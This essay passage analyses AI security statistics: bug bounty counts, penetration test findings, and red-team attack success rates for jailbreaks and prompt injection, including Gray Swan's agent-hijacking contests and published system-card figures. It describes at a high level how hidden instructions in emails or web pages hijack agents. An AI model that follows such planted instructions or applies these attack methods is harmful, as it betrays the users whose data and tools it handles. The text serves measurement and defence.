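HackerOne's headline figure for 2025 was a 210% increase in valid AI reports from July 2024 to June 2025, compared with the previous twelve months. The number of programmes it associates with AI rose 270% over the same period, to 1,121, which implies about 303 the year before.

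An increase of 210% means that the new figure is 3.10 times the old one, and an increase of 270% means 3.70 times. Dividing 3.10 by 3.70 gives 0.84, so valid AI reports per programme *fell* by about 16%. The same division works for the other growth rates:

| Measure | Growth | Multiple | Change per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | +210% | 3.10 | −16% |
| Prompt injection reports | +540% | 6.40 | +73% |
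| Sensitive information disclosure reports | +152% | 2.52 | −32% |
| Bounties paid for AI flaws | +339% | 4.39 | +19% |

Unlike the other report counts, prompt injection reports rose much faster than the number of programmes, and their share of valid AI reports roughly doubled. Assistants may have become easier to hijack, perhaps because companies connected them to more data and tools. Researchers were also training for this attack. HackerOne reports that 82% of surveyed researchers were developing prompt injection skills. Only 58% said they were learning AI security at all, so the 82% is presumably a share of that group, or close to half of everyone surveyed.

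Total AI bounties grew by a factor of 4.39 and valid AI reports by a factor of 3.10, so the amount paid per valid AI report rose 42%. HackerOne's average bounty for all kinds of flaw rose 4%. Customers may have raised their AI rewards, which would partly explain the growth in reports, or researchers may have found more serious flaws. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (2025) puts AI bounties at just over $2.1 million, which is still less than 3% of everything HackerOne's customers paid.

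The 210% increase also covers more than security. HackerOne classifies 35% of it as AI safety, including "ethical misuse" and inaccurate outputs. Some of these reports would not count as vulnerabilities in a database such as the CVE catalogue.

### What the 270% counts

The per-programme figures depend on what the number 1,121 counts, and published accounts differ. HackerOne (2025) stated in its press release that 1,121 customer programmes "included AI in scope", and presented this as evidence that companies were putting more AI into production. SecurityBrief Asia reported 1,121 new AI assets, up 73%. An asset is a single item in a programme's scope, such as one app, and a programme can list many. Dividing by 73% growth instead of 270% would turn the 16% fall into a 79% rise.

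The full report shows that the unit is programs, since its summary counts "Programs with AI in Scope or with a Valid AI Report". Williams gives the same definition in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, on HackerOne's site. The mention of assets may be left over from HackerOne's 2024 report, which did count AI assets and showed a 171% rise.

Because of the "or", a valid AI report can add a programme to the denominator. For example, 100 programmes with AI in scope might receive 100 valid AI reports in one year. The next year, they might receive 100 again, while 50 programmes that never listed any AI product receive one each. Reports and counted programmes would both rise by 50%, so the ratio would stay at one. Under HackerOne's definition, reports per programme will therefore understate any growth that comes from flaws found in programmes not previously counted.

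The division also counts a programme that added an AI product in May the same as one that had its product in scope all year. If the 303 original programmes were open to AI reports throughout both years and the 818 newcomers joined evenly through the second, the newcomers were open for six months on average. The second year would then have had the equivalent of 712 full-year programmes, 2.35 times the first year's 303, and valid reports per full-year programme would have risen by 32%. If many of the original 303 had themselves joined partway through the first year, the rise would shrink or disappear. The 16% fall is therefore not good evidence that AI products became safer. The 210% increase is not by itself evidence that they became less safe either, because the number of programmes grew even faster.

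In HackerOne's surveys, the share of researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% to 19%. If the total number of active researchers stayed about the same, the number of AI specialists per programme fell by 43%, and each specialist produced, on average, about 47% more valid AI reports. A fall in reports per programme could then simply mean that researchers had more programmes to cover.

### A second year that does not fit the first

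In its next annual figures, for July 2025 to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) reported that valid AI reports had grown 222%, this time measured over two years instead of one. If the starting point is the same as in the earlier report, the count was 3.10 times its original level after one year and 3.22 times after two. AI reports would then have grown only about 4% in the second year (3.22 ÷ 3.10), while valid reports of every kind grew nearly 9%, from about 84,900 to 92,194.

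HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years. The 2025 report gave 3.7-fold growth in one year. Both figures seem to start from the same year, but they probably use different definitions. If the definitions were the same, the number of programmes would have fallen by 46% in the second year, from 1,121 to about 600, even though Sprague was describing an expansion. More likely, Sprague's figure leaves out programmes that merely received an AI report.

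HackerOne also seems to have changed how it sorts the reports. The 2025 edition used categories from an older OWASP list of risks for language model applications, such as "insecure output handling" and "overreliance". The 2026 figures use names from a newer OWASP list, including "improper output handling", "misinformation" and "system prompt leakage" (getting an assistant to reveal its developer's hidden instructions). The older list had no separate category for system prompt leakage, so the reported 557% rise in that category must depend on relabelled old reports or a very small starting number. If HackerOne changed the categories, it may also have changed which reports it counts as AI reports.

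The 4% figure is therefore too unreliable to cite as proof of a slowdown. The comparison is more useful as a warning about the per-programme figures. In the 2026 numbers alone, reports grew 3.22-fold and programmes twofold over two years, so reports per programme rose by 61%. The 2025 numbers show a 16% fall in reports per programme in one year. The difference may come mostly from a change in how HackerOne counts programmes.

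### How many reports are real

All these figures count only valid reports, so they depend on how well reviewers separate real flaws from false ones. In spring 2026, HackerOne said that about 25% of findings on its platform were "confirmed exploitable", and that this rate had held steady while submissions grew 76% in a year. The 25% figure covers all software, not just AI systems. Sprague argued in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that the extra reports reflect real vulnerabilities and not just noise.

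That claim is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's annual totals. If submissions had risen 76% over the whole year and the valid share had stayed the same, valid reports would also have risen 76%, but they rose only 9%. Perhaps the 76% compares only the busiest recent months with the same months a year earlier. Some reports may also have been waiting for review, and "confirmed exploitable" may be a different test from "valid".

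The bug bounty for curl, a free program for transferring data, fared much worse for a while. Curl is not an AI system, but it has perhaps thirty billion installations and its maintainers publish unusually detailed records of their bounty. Stenberg, the project's founder, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts that the programme received 477 submissions in its first five and a half years. The maintainers confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, or about 15%. Another 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%, as people sent in long, plausible reports that AI tools had made up. Each report occupied three or four volunteers, sometimes for hours. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

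HackerOne's 25% and curl's 5% are compatible because the first is an average over many programmes and curl was an outlier. With HackerOne's help, Stenberg compared curl's bounty with other open-source bounties, such as Ruby's and Rails's, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply.

Curl's confirmation rate also recovered quickly. The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026 without offering money, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem, even though submissions were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The confirmed share was back to 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. An analyst who assumed in early 2026 that AI-assisted reports were mostly false would have been wrong within weeks.

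The confirmed share also depends on where reviewers draw the line between a vulnerability and a bug. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl a list of 45 findings it labeled security vulnerabilities (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers agreed that five (11%) were vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all, and one as completely wrong. Stenberg still considered the reports high quality. A count based on the scanner's labels would be nine times the maintainers' count, though the maintainers agreed that most of the findings identified something in the code that needed fixing.

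Findings can also be rather dull even when a high share of them are valid. Hackbots, HackerOne's name for autonomous agents that search for flaws, submitted more than 1,100 reports during the 2025 reporting period, and nearly half were valid. According to Williams, 78% of the valid reports described cross-site scripting, the old website flaw that also led Trend Micro's ranking.

Companies have changed their bug bounty rules in response to the surge in reports, and these changes will affect future counts. Apple limited the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Such a cap can keep out reports of real flaws as well as invalid ones. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

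Since 26 October 2026, curl's maintainers have asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and they close such reports on HackerOne as "informative". Stenberg (2026) estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Curl's valid reports on HackerOne should therefore drop to almost nothing, even if its code doesn't change.

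### Rewards, researchers and tools

For its 2025 report, HackerOne studied 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%. It compared the number of valid reports in the twelve weeks before and after each cut. The number fell by 22% on average, and it fell in 73% of the programmes.

The result for critical vulnerabilities is less clear. The report's text says they fell by half, but its graphic and Williams's article say that half of the *programmes* saw a decline. The second claim is much weaker evidence, because about half of programmes might see a decline by chance. The study also has no comparison group of programmes that kept their rewards unchanged, which matters because companies may cut rewards just after a burst of reports, when the number would have fallen anyway. The 22% figure probably has the right direction, but it is too uncertain to use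 as a correction factor.

A few people can also have a large effect on the figures. Of the first 69 rewards that curl paid, 25 went to one researcher, Harry Sintonen, and the other 44 went to 26 people. Without Sintonen's reports, curl's public record would have looked much better, at least until someone else found the same flaws.

Better tools have lately affected curl's vulnerability count more than bounties have. stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl*, a third-party tally, lists nine published vulnerabilities for 2025 and 69 for 2026 by late October. Curl paid no bounties after January, so rewards can't explain the increase. It is also implausible that a thirty-year-old program became more than seven times less secure in ten months. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, in the first half of 2026, that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were longer, more detailed and much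 better than before.

The same record shows how far severity scores can diverge. Stenberg wrote that every curl vulnerability of the past few years had been of low or medium severity, with the last high one dating from October 2023. But the 2026 entries in the tally average 7.63 out of 10, which is in the high range. Curl's maintainers discourage using CVSS scores and rate the flaws themselves, so anyone comparing severity across products needs to know who did the rating.

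### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a client hires testers to attack a named system for an agreed period. This avoids one weakness of bounties, because somebody has examined each system. The security consultancy Cobalt publishes yearly figures from its tests. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports that in the latest figures, 32% of findings in AI and language model applications were high risk, compared with 13% in Cobalt's tests more generally.

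The 32% is the share of findings rated high risk, not the share of AI applications with a high-risk flaw. Suppose Cobalt's testers examined 100 AI applications and found 400 flaws, of which 128 (32%) were high risk. Those 128 could be spread over all 100 applications or concentrated in 20 of them, so the share of applications with a high-risk flaw could be 100% or 20%.

The comparison with ordinary software has a similar problem. Suppose testers find ten flaws in a typical web application, 13% of them high risk, and four in a typical AI application, 32% of them high risk. That makes 1.3 serious flaws in the web application and 1.28 in the AI application. The two would be about equally dangerous, and the AI share would be higher only because testers recorded fewer minor flaws. This may well happen, because testers have had decades to build checklists of small web faults and much less time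 to build them for language models. But AI flaws may also be more severe, since a successful prompt injection often gives an attacker access to everything the model can reach, as several experts interviewed by CSO Online argue. Cobalt could help decide between these explanations by publishing the number of serious flaws per application and the share of applications with at least one.

Even those figures would describe only Cobalt's clients. A company that pays for a test may do so because it takes security seriously, and then its systems are probably better than average. But a company may also submit only its riskiest product, or test an early version and fix the flaws before release, and then the figures would make deployed systems look worse than they are. The net direction of the error is unknown. Many AI systems also never appear in such data. In a HackerOne survey (2026), only 66% of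 respondents reported formally testing 61% or more of their AI systems.

Cobalt also found that clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws in language model applications, the lowest share for any type of application it tests. Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com told CSO Online that developers know how to repair a traditional injection flaw but often have no established method for a prompt injection. That seems a good explanation, but the share could also be low partly because the flaws were found more recently. If AI testing is growing quickly, clients have had less time, on average, to fix the flaws it finds. A fair comparison would use the share of flaws fixed within a set time of discovery, such as 90 days.

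### What confirmed flaws can support

Bounty data consists of real flaws. A researcher has demonstrated each one on an actual product, and the customer has accepted it and usually paid for it. Few other sources of AI security statistics are checked as strictly. (HackerOne's report also includes some weaker material, such as a figure from an IBM survey that 97% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls.) The prompt injection reports are strong evidence that the attack works against commercial products, so a company with a similar assistant has good reason to test for it.

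The reply holds for whether flaws exist, but not for how common they are. HackerOne could get closer to prevalence with data it already holds. To count its 1,121 programmes, it had to know which ones had AI in scope and which had received a valid AI report. Suppose 900 had AI in scope and 300 of those received at least one valid report about it. Then at least a third of those 900 programmes had an AI flaw during the year, apart from any reports accepted by mistake. The true share would be higher by an unknown amount because researchers miss flaws, and the figure would apply only to HackerOne's customers. Unlike the 210% growth figure, though, it would be a minimum with a clear denominator.

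## Red-team tests and attack success rates

Bug bounty statistics leave out failed attempts. A researcher who spends a week on an assistant and finds nothing files no report, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each valid report. Red teams can record every attempt and calculate an attack success rate. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish such rates for their models, but testers can change the rate enormously without anyone changing the AI system. The rate therefore doesn't measure the model alone.

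### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical comparison to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages as estimates of how future patients will do. They would reject a trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, no matter how many patients it had.

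Suppose a red team sends a chatbot 100 requests for help with fraud and judges that it complied with 30. The quantity this 30% estimates depends on three choices. The success criteria determine whether a vague outline of a scam counts or only a usable plan. The distribution of goals determines which kinds of fraud the testers ask about and how often. The test conditions cover what the attacker knows, which tools the attacker has and how many tries are allowed. If two red teams make any of these choices differently, their rates estimate different quantities, even if both call the result an "attack success rate".

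According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if their target quantities match and each rate is a valid measurement of its target. A valid measurement needs requests that represent the intended goals and a judge that can tell success from failure. Confidence intervals don't show whether either condition is met, since they only account for sampling error.

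### The number of tries

Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak method with a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang's team had calculated the two rates differently. For the rival, Huang's team generated one final response to each harmful request and judged it. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that one.

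If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. If all the requests were equally hard, a method would need only about a 0.6% chance per try to reach an 89% success rate over 392 tries.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, the single-try success rate was about 20% under most settings. That is lower than the rival's 31%, so the rival may have been the better method on a single try, although the two experiments were not identical.

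A best-of-392 rate can be valid for an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer, since that person can generate 392 responses at almost no cost and will use the best one. A bank customer who gets locked out after three strange messages has far fewer attempts. It is a mistake to compare a rate for one of these attackers with a rate for the other.

You can't calculate the success rate over many tries from the single-try rate alone, because that average doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. Suppose one chatbot always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while a second has a 20% chance of complying with each of the 100. Both have a single-try rate of 20%. After 49 tries per request, the first chatbot's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. Some settings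 barely changed the average single-try rate but greatly raised the rate after 49 tries, because more of the requests had at least a small chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a study by Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method got about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, which was the unmodified harmful request, got only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, the success rate reached 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and many of the others less than 60%, so most of the methods' apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries. The new test used a different judge and different settings, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Llama 2 is now mainly of historical interest, but extra tries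 can raise the success rate on any model whose answers vary from one try to the next.

### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. They highlighted political activities, where attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy and found that complying with one would have been a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

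The adult content category had the same problem. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can give without breaking the rules under any reasonable reading. The high baseline rates, at least 80% in some categories, should have been a warning. If a model complies with nearly every request before anyone tries to trick it, the model may be very unsafe, or the requests may be harmless.

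People also disagree about success criteria outside academic tests. After a researcher reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company examined the examples and disputed the finding, according to SecurityWeek. It concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. The remaining outputs might count as successes if a jailbreak means getting any answer the model should have refused, but not if the answer has to give real help to a criminal. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the stricter definition, though that definition could still be the right one.

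Even with agreed criteria, red teams usually rely on a judge to apply them to thousands of responses. The judge is often another language model and sometimes a simple rule that looks for certain phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet its verdicts produce success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

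The difference comes from the kind of mistake the judge makes. Out of 100 responses from each system, 50 are harmful. For the first system, the judge catches 38 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, for a total of 46 flagged. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a total of 60. The correction formula for test errors would give 50% for both systems, but only if the testers had measured the judge's errors on each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

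In practice, the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored the same jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Andriushchenko's team also noticed that both kinds of judge often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely did this with other models.

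### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public contest to attack AI agents, which the AI security company Gray Swan ran between 8 March and 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored the contest together with several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. They attacked 22 models in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools and records. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records.

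Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. But every model failed at least once on every kind of harmful behaviour the organisers chose, so the failure rate by that measure was 100%. The organisers' main measure was successes per user session, which came to 12.7%. If that average holds across the whole contest, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each.

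The number of attempts explains much of the gap between 3.4% and 100%. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were 968 combinations, and each received about 1,860 attempts on average. An agent that failed only once in 500 attempts would still have a 98% chance of failing at least once in 1,860. The attempts were not spread evenly, but few agents could get through a contest of this size without failing.

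The organisers also ran a test with far fewer tries. They selected 4,700 attacks that had worked in the contest and used them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With a single attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. This is much stronger evidence of weakness than the 100% from the contest. However, these rates are for an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, whereas most of the contest's participants had to find their own.

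Gray Swan ran a follow-up in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models with prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and code. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Its co-authors include staff of the British institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several AI companies.

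Participants in this contest could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The success rate per submission was 12.8%, four times the rate per attempt, because participants had already left out most of the obvious failures. The rate per attempt may be slightly too low, because a successful attack counted as a failure if the participant didn't notice it had worked and never submitted it.

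The first contest's 3.4% and the second's 3.2% can't be compared to tell whether security changed, because the models, scenarios and rules were all different. In the second contest, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from noticing it in the agent's final answer.

That extra requirement lowered the success rates substantially. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts. It seems to have taken the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the requirements for the final answer. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Only about a quarter of its harmful actions met the requirements, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus under the contest's rules, but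 only about 8 times as vulnerable if any harmful action counts, as it probably would for an owner whose agent had deleted a database.

The phrase "all models proved vulnerable" means that each of the 13 models failed at least once, but their results differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on all 37 behaviours in the final results, while Opus 4.5 failed on 13.

### Who the attackers were

The rates also depend on who took part. In the second contest, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect. One person contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

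Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both, so the average real attack probably succeeds less often. But the 3.2% rate averages over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker could exceed it. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. Qwen3 VL reached 53% and Nova 1 Premier 51%, so Gemini was no longer the most vulnerable model.

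The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another single-try attack success rate for Opus 4.5, 4.7%, from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Gray Swan's tests have thus given the same model single-try rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.7%, and the biggest difference between the tests is which attacks they included.

The security company Pangea held its own month-long contest in March 2025. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that more than 800 participants from 85 countries tried to get past the safeguards in three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. About one in ten of their nearly 330,000 attempts got past basic guardrails. BetaNews doesn't mention what they could win, so it is hard to compare their motivation with that of participants in Gray Swan's two contests, where the prize money came to about $86 per person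 in each.

Pangea designed the rooms in its contest as a game with easy and hard levels, and more easy levels would have raised its 10% success rate. That rate is about three times Gray Swan's 3.4%, but the difference doesn't show that the systems in Pangea's contest were three times as weak. Nor does the 10% measure the share of companies whose AI systems are vulnerable, because the sample included no company's deployed system. Participants did find that an attack that had failed could later succeed with identical wording, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a system is safe.

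### Developers' results by number of tries

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through. The better cards report success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan built from its contests together with the British and American institutes and several developers. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

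| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Even in this comparison, the test conditions differed slightly. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard filters but without their special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

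The rates in the table rise more slowly than the formula for independent tries predicts. With a 0.6% chance per try, Fable 5 should reach 8.6% after 15 tries, but it reached 6.5%. The gap grows with the number of tries. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and extra tries on the hard ones usually fail. Applying the formula to a single-try rate therefore tends to overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker, so testers have to measure the rate at the larger number of tries.

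Attack success rates depend on the kind of task as much as on the number of tries, so accurate reports about the same model can give very different figures. VentureBeat reported that, in a February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

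Safeguards can make an even bigger difference. According to another VentureBeat article, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The higher rate is relevant to developers who build applications directly on the model, and the lower rate to customers who use Anthropic's finished product.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with Anthropic's. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). OpenAI trained its own AI model, GPT-Red, to generate the direct attacks. The 3.77% is nearly 38 times the single-try rate for Fable 5.1, but the ratio is meaningless because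 the two companies used different attacks and scenarios. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score against known attacks, for which higher is better, whereas a lower attack success rate is better.

### Better attackers and changing benchmarks

Anthropic's September card shows unusually clearly how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from experience how to break models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The percentages below are the share of attempts that succeeded without special protections, and the fractions are the share of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used their reasoning mode, in which they think before answering.

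| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31/40) | 56.87% (38/40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31/40) | 86.87% (40/40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27/40) | 90.93% (40/40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7/40) | 19.47% (36/40) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the older attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one, which made it the weakest model in the table against the stronger attacker. It had looked more than three times as secure as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but a developer who chose it over Fable 5.1 based on that result would have chosen wrongly if real attackers resemble the stronger version.

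The test may not resemble real attacks. Anthropic calls it highly permissive because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios it then used for the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. The 90.93% figure is probably much too high as an estimate of how often ordinary attacks succeed, though the earlier 2.68% almost certainly understated what a well-resourced attacker could do with enough practice.

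The 9.26% in the Fable 5.1 row mostly measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has filters that pass requests resembling cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in the test with the older attacker. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The combined figure is the right one for a customer, who gets the model and its filters as one system, but it is a poor guide to how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks on its own.

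Benchmarks also change between system cards. In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of tries. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports, and the new results also included answers from the fallback model. The attack success rate appears to have more than doubled in two months, but the change of benchmark could easily account for the whole increase.

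Anthropic has to keep changing the benchmark because developers can train against known attacks, and a model may then resist those while remaining open to new ones. Models that were targets in a contest tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic now reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison within one card fairer, but it removes some of the older models needed to follow a trend.

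Testers' mistakes can distort attack success rates. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs of Claude 5 models, labelled "without thinking", had used the reasoning mode because a default setting had changed. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeed 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without, so a wrong label can change the reported rate about twentyfold.

### What a rate of zero means

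The Decoder's article also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's September card likewise reports that, with the strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, at ten attempts each.

These are good results, but some scenarios could be vulnerable even if none in the sample were. If 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. So even with perfect sampling, the September test could not rule out that one scenario in 40 was vulnerable.

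The sample was not random, and testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, before using them on the later ones. The zero therefore shows that the current safeguards stop a particular set of older attacks. It doesn't show whether they would stop an attacker who could study and adapt to them, and the results for the stronger version of Shade are a reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

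### When every tested system breaks

One successful attack proves that a system can fail, however many attempts were made or allowed. Participants in the 2025 contest successfully attacked all 22 models, which would refute any developer's claim that one of them was immune to prompt injection. Such proof can be enough to decide, for example, that an agent should not make large payments without human approval.

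An attack success rate doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, which also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose a company's agent reads a million emails a year, and hidden instructions hijack it in 3.2% of attempts, the rate in the second Gray Swan contest. If one email in 10,000 contains such an attack, the agent faces 100 attacks and is hijacked about three times a year. If only one in a million does, the same success rate produces about one hijacking every 31 years. Contests don't show how common attacks are elsewhere, because nearly everyone who takes part is there to attack.

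An attack with a low success rate can still be a serious risk, because attackers can target many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would hijack one agent on average. Limiting repeated attempts from the same sender to the same user would not help, because each victim receives only one.

The damage from a successful attack also depends on what the agent can access and on safeguards outside the model. Participants in the 2025 contest obtained fake medical records and made agents place fake orders. A real clinic might have limited its agent to one patient's file at a time, or had a program that blocked the request, and then the same manipulation would have harmed nobody. But a real agent may also have more access than the simulated one, and then a single successful attack could be worse than anything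 in the contest.

The "22 out of 22" result also doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are among deployed AI systems. The organisers chose well-known models and tested them in scenarios they had designed. Thousands of companies might use one of those models, each with different tools, permissions and safeguards, and the contest tested none of their products. Gray Swan's latest public contest, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is a three-week bug bounty on prompt injection against production agents. This should give better evidence about how products fail, though with the usual selection problems of a bug bounty.

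## Scans of deployed systems and published code

In a scan, a program runs the same test on every system in a large list, such as all the servers in a public registry or all the add-ons in a marketplace. The published rate is the share of those systems that the program flags. Contests and bug bounties rarely state such a denominator, so scans come closer to measuring prevalence.

Researchers first tested AI applications by hand. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in outside material could take over applications built on language models. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, classifies their work as a single proof of concept. Such tests could show that an attack worked, but they covered too few applications to estimate how many were vulnerable to it. A scan can cover tens of thousands of systems, though its results depend on which systems it leaves out and how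 much an automatic test can detect.

### Companies that sell AI

The security company Black Kite found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (November 2026).

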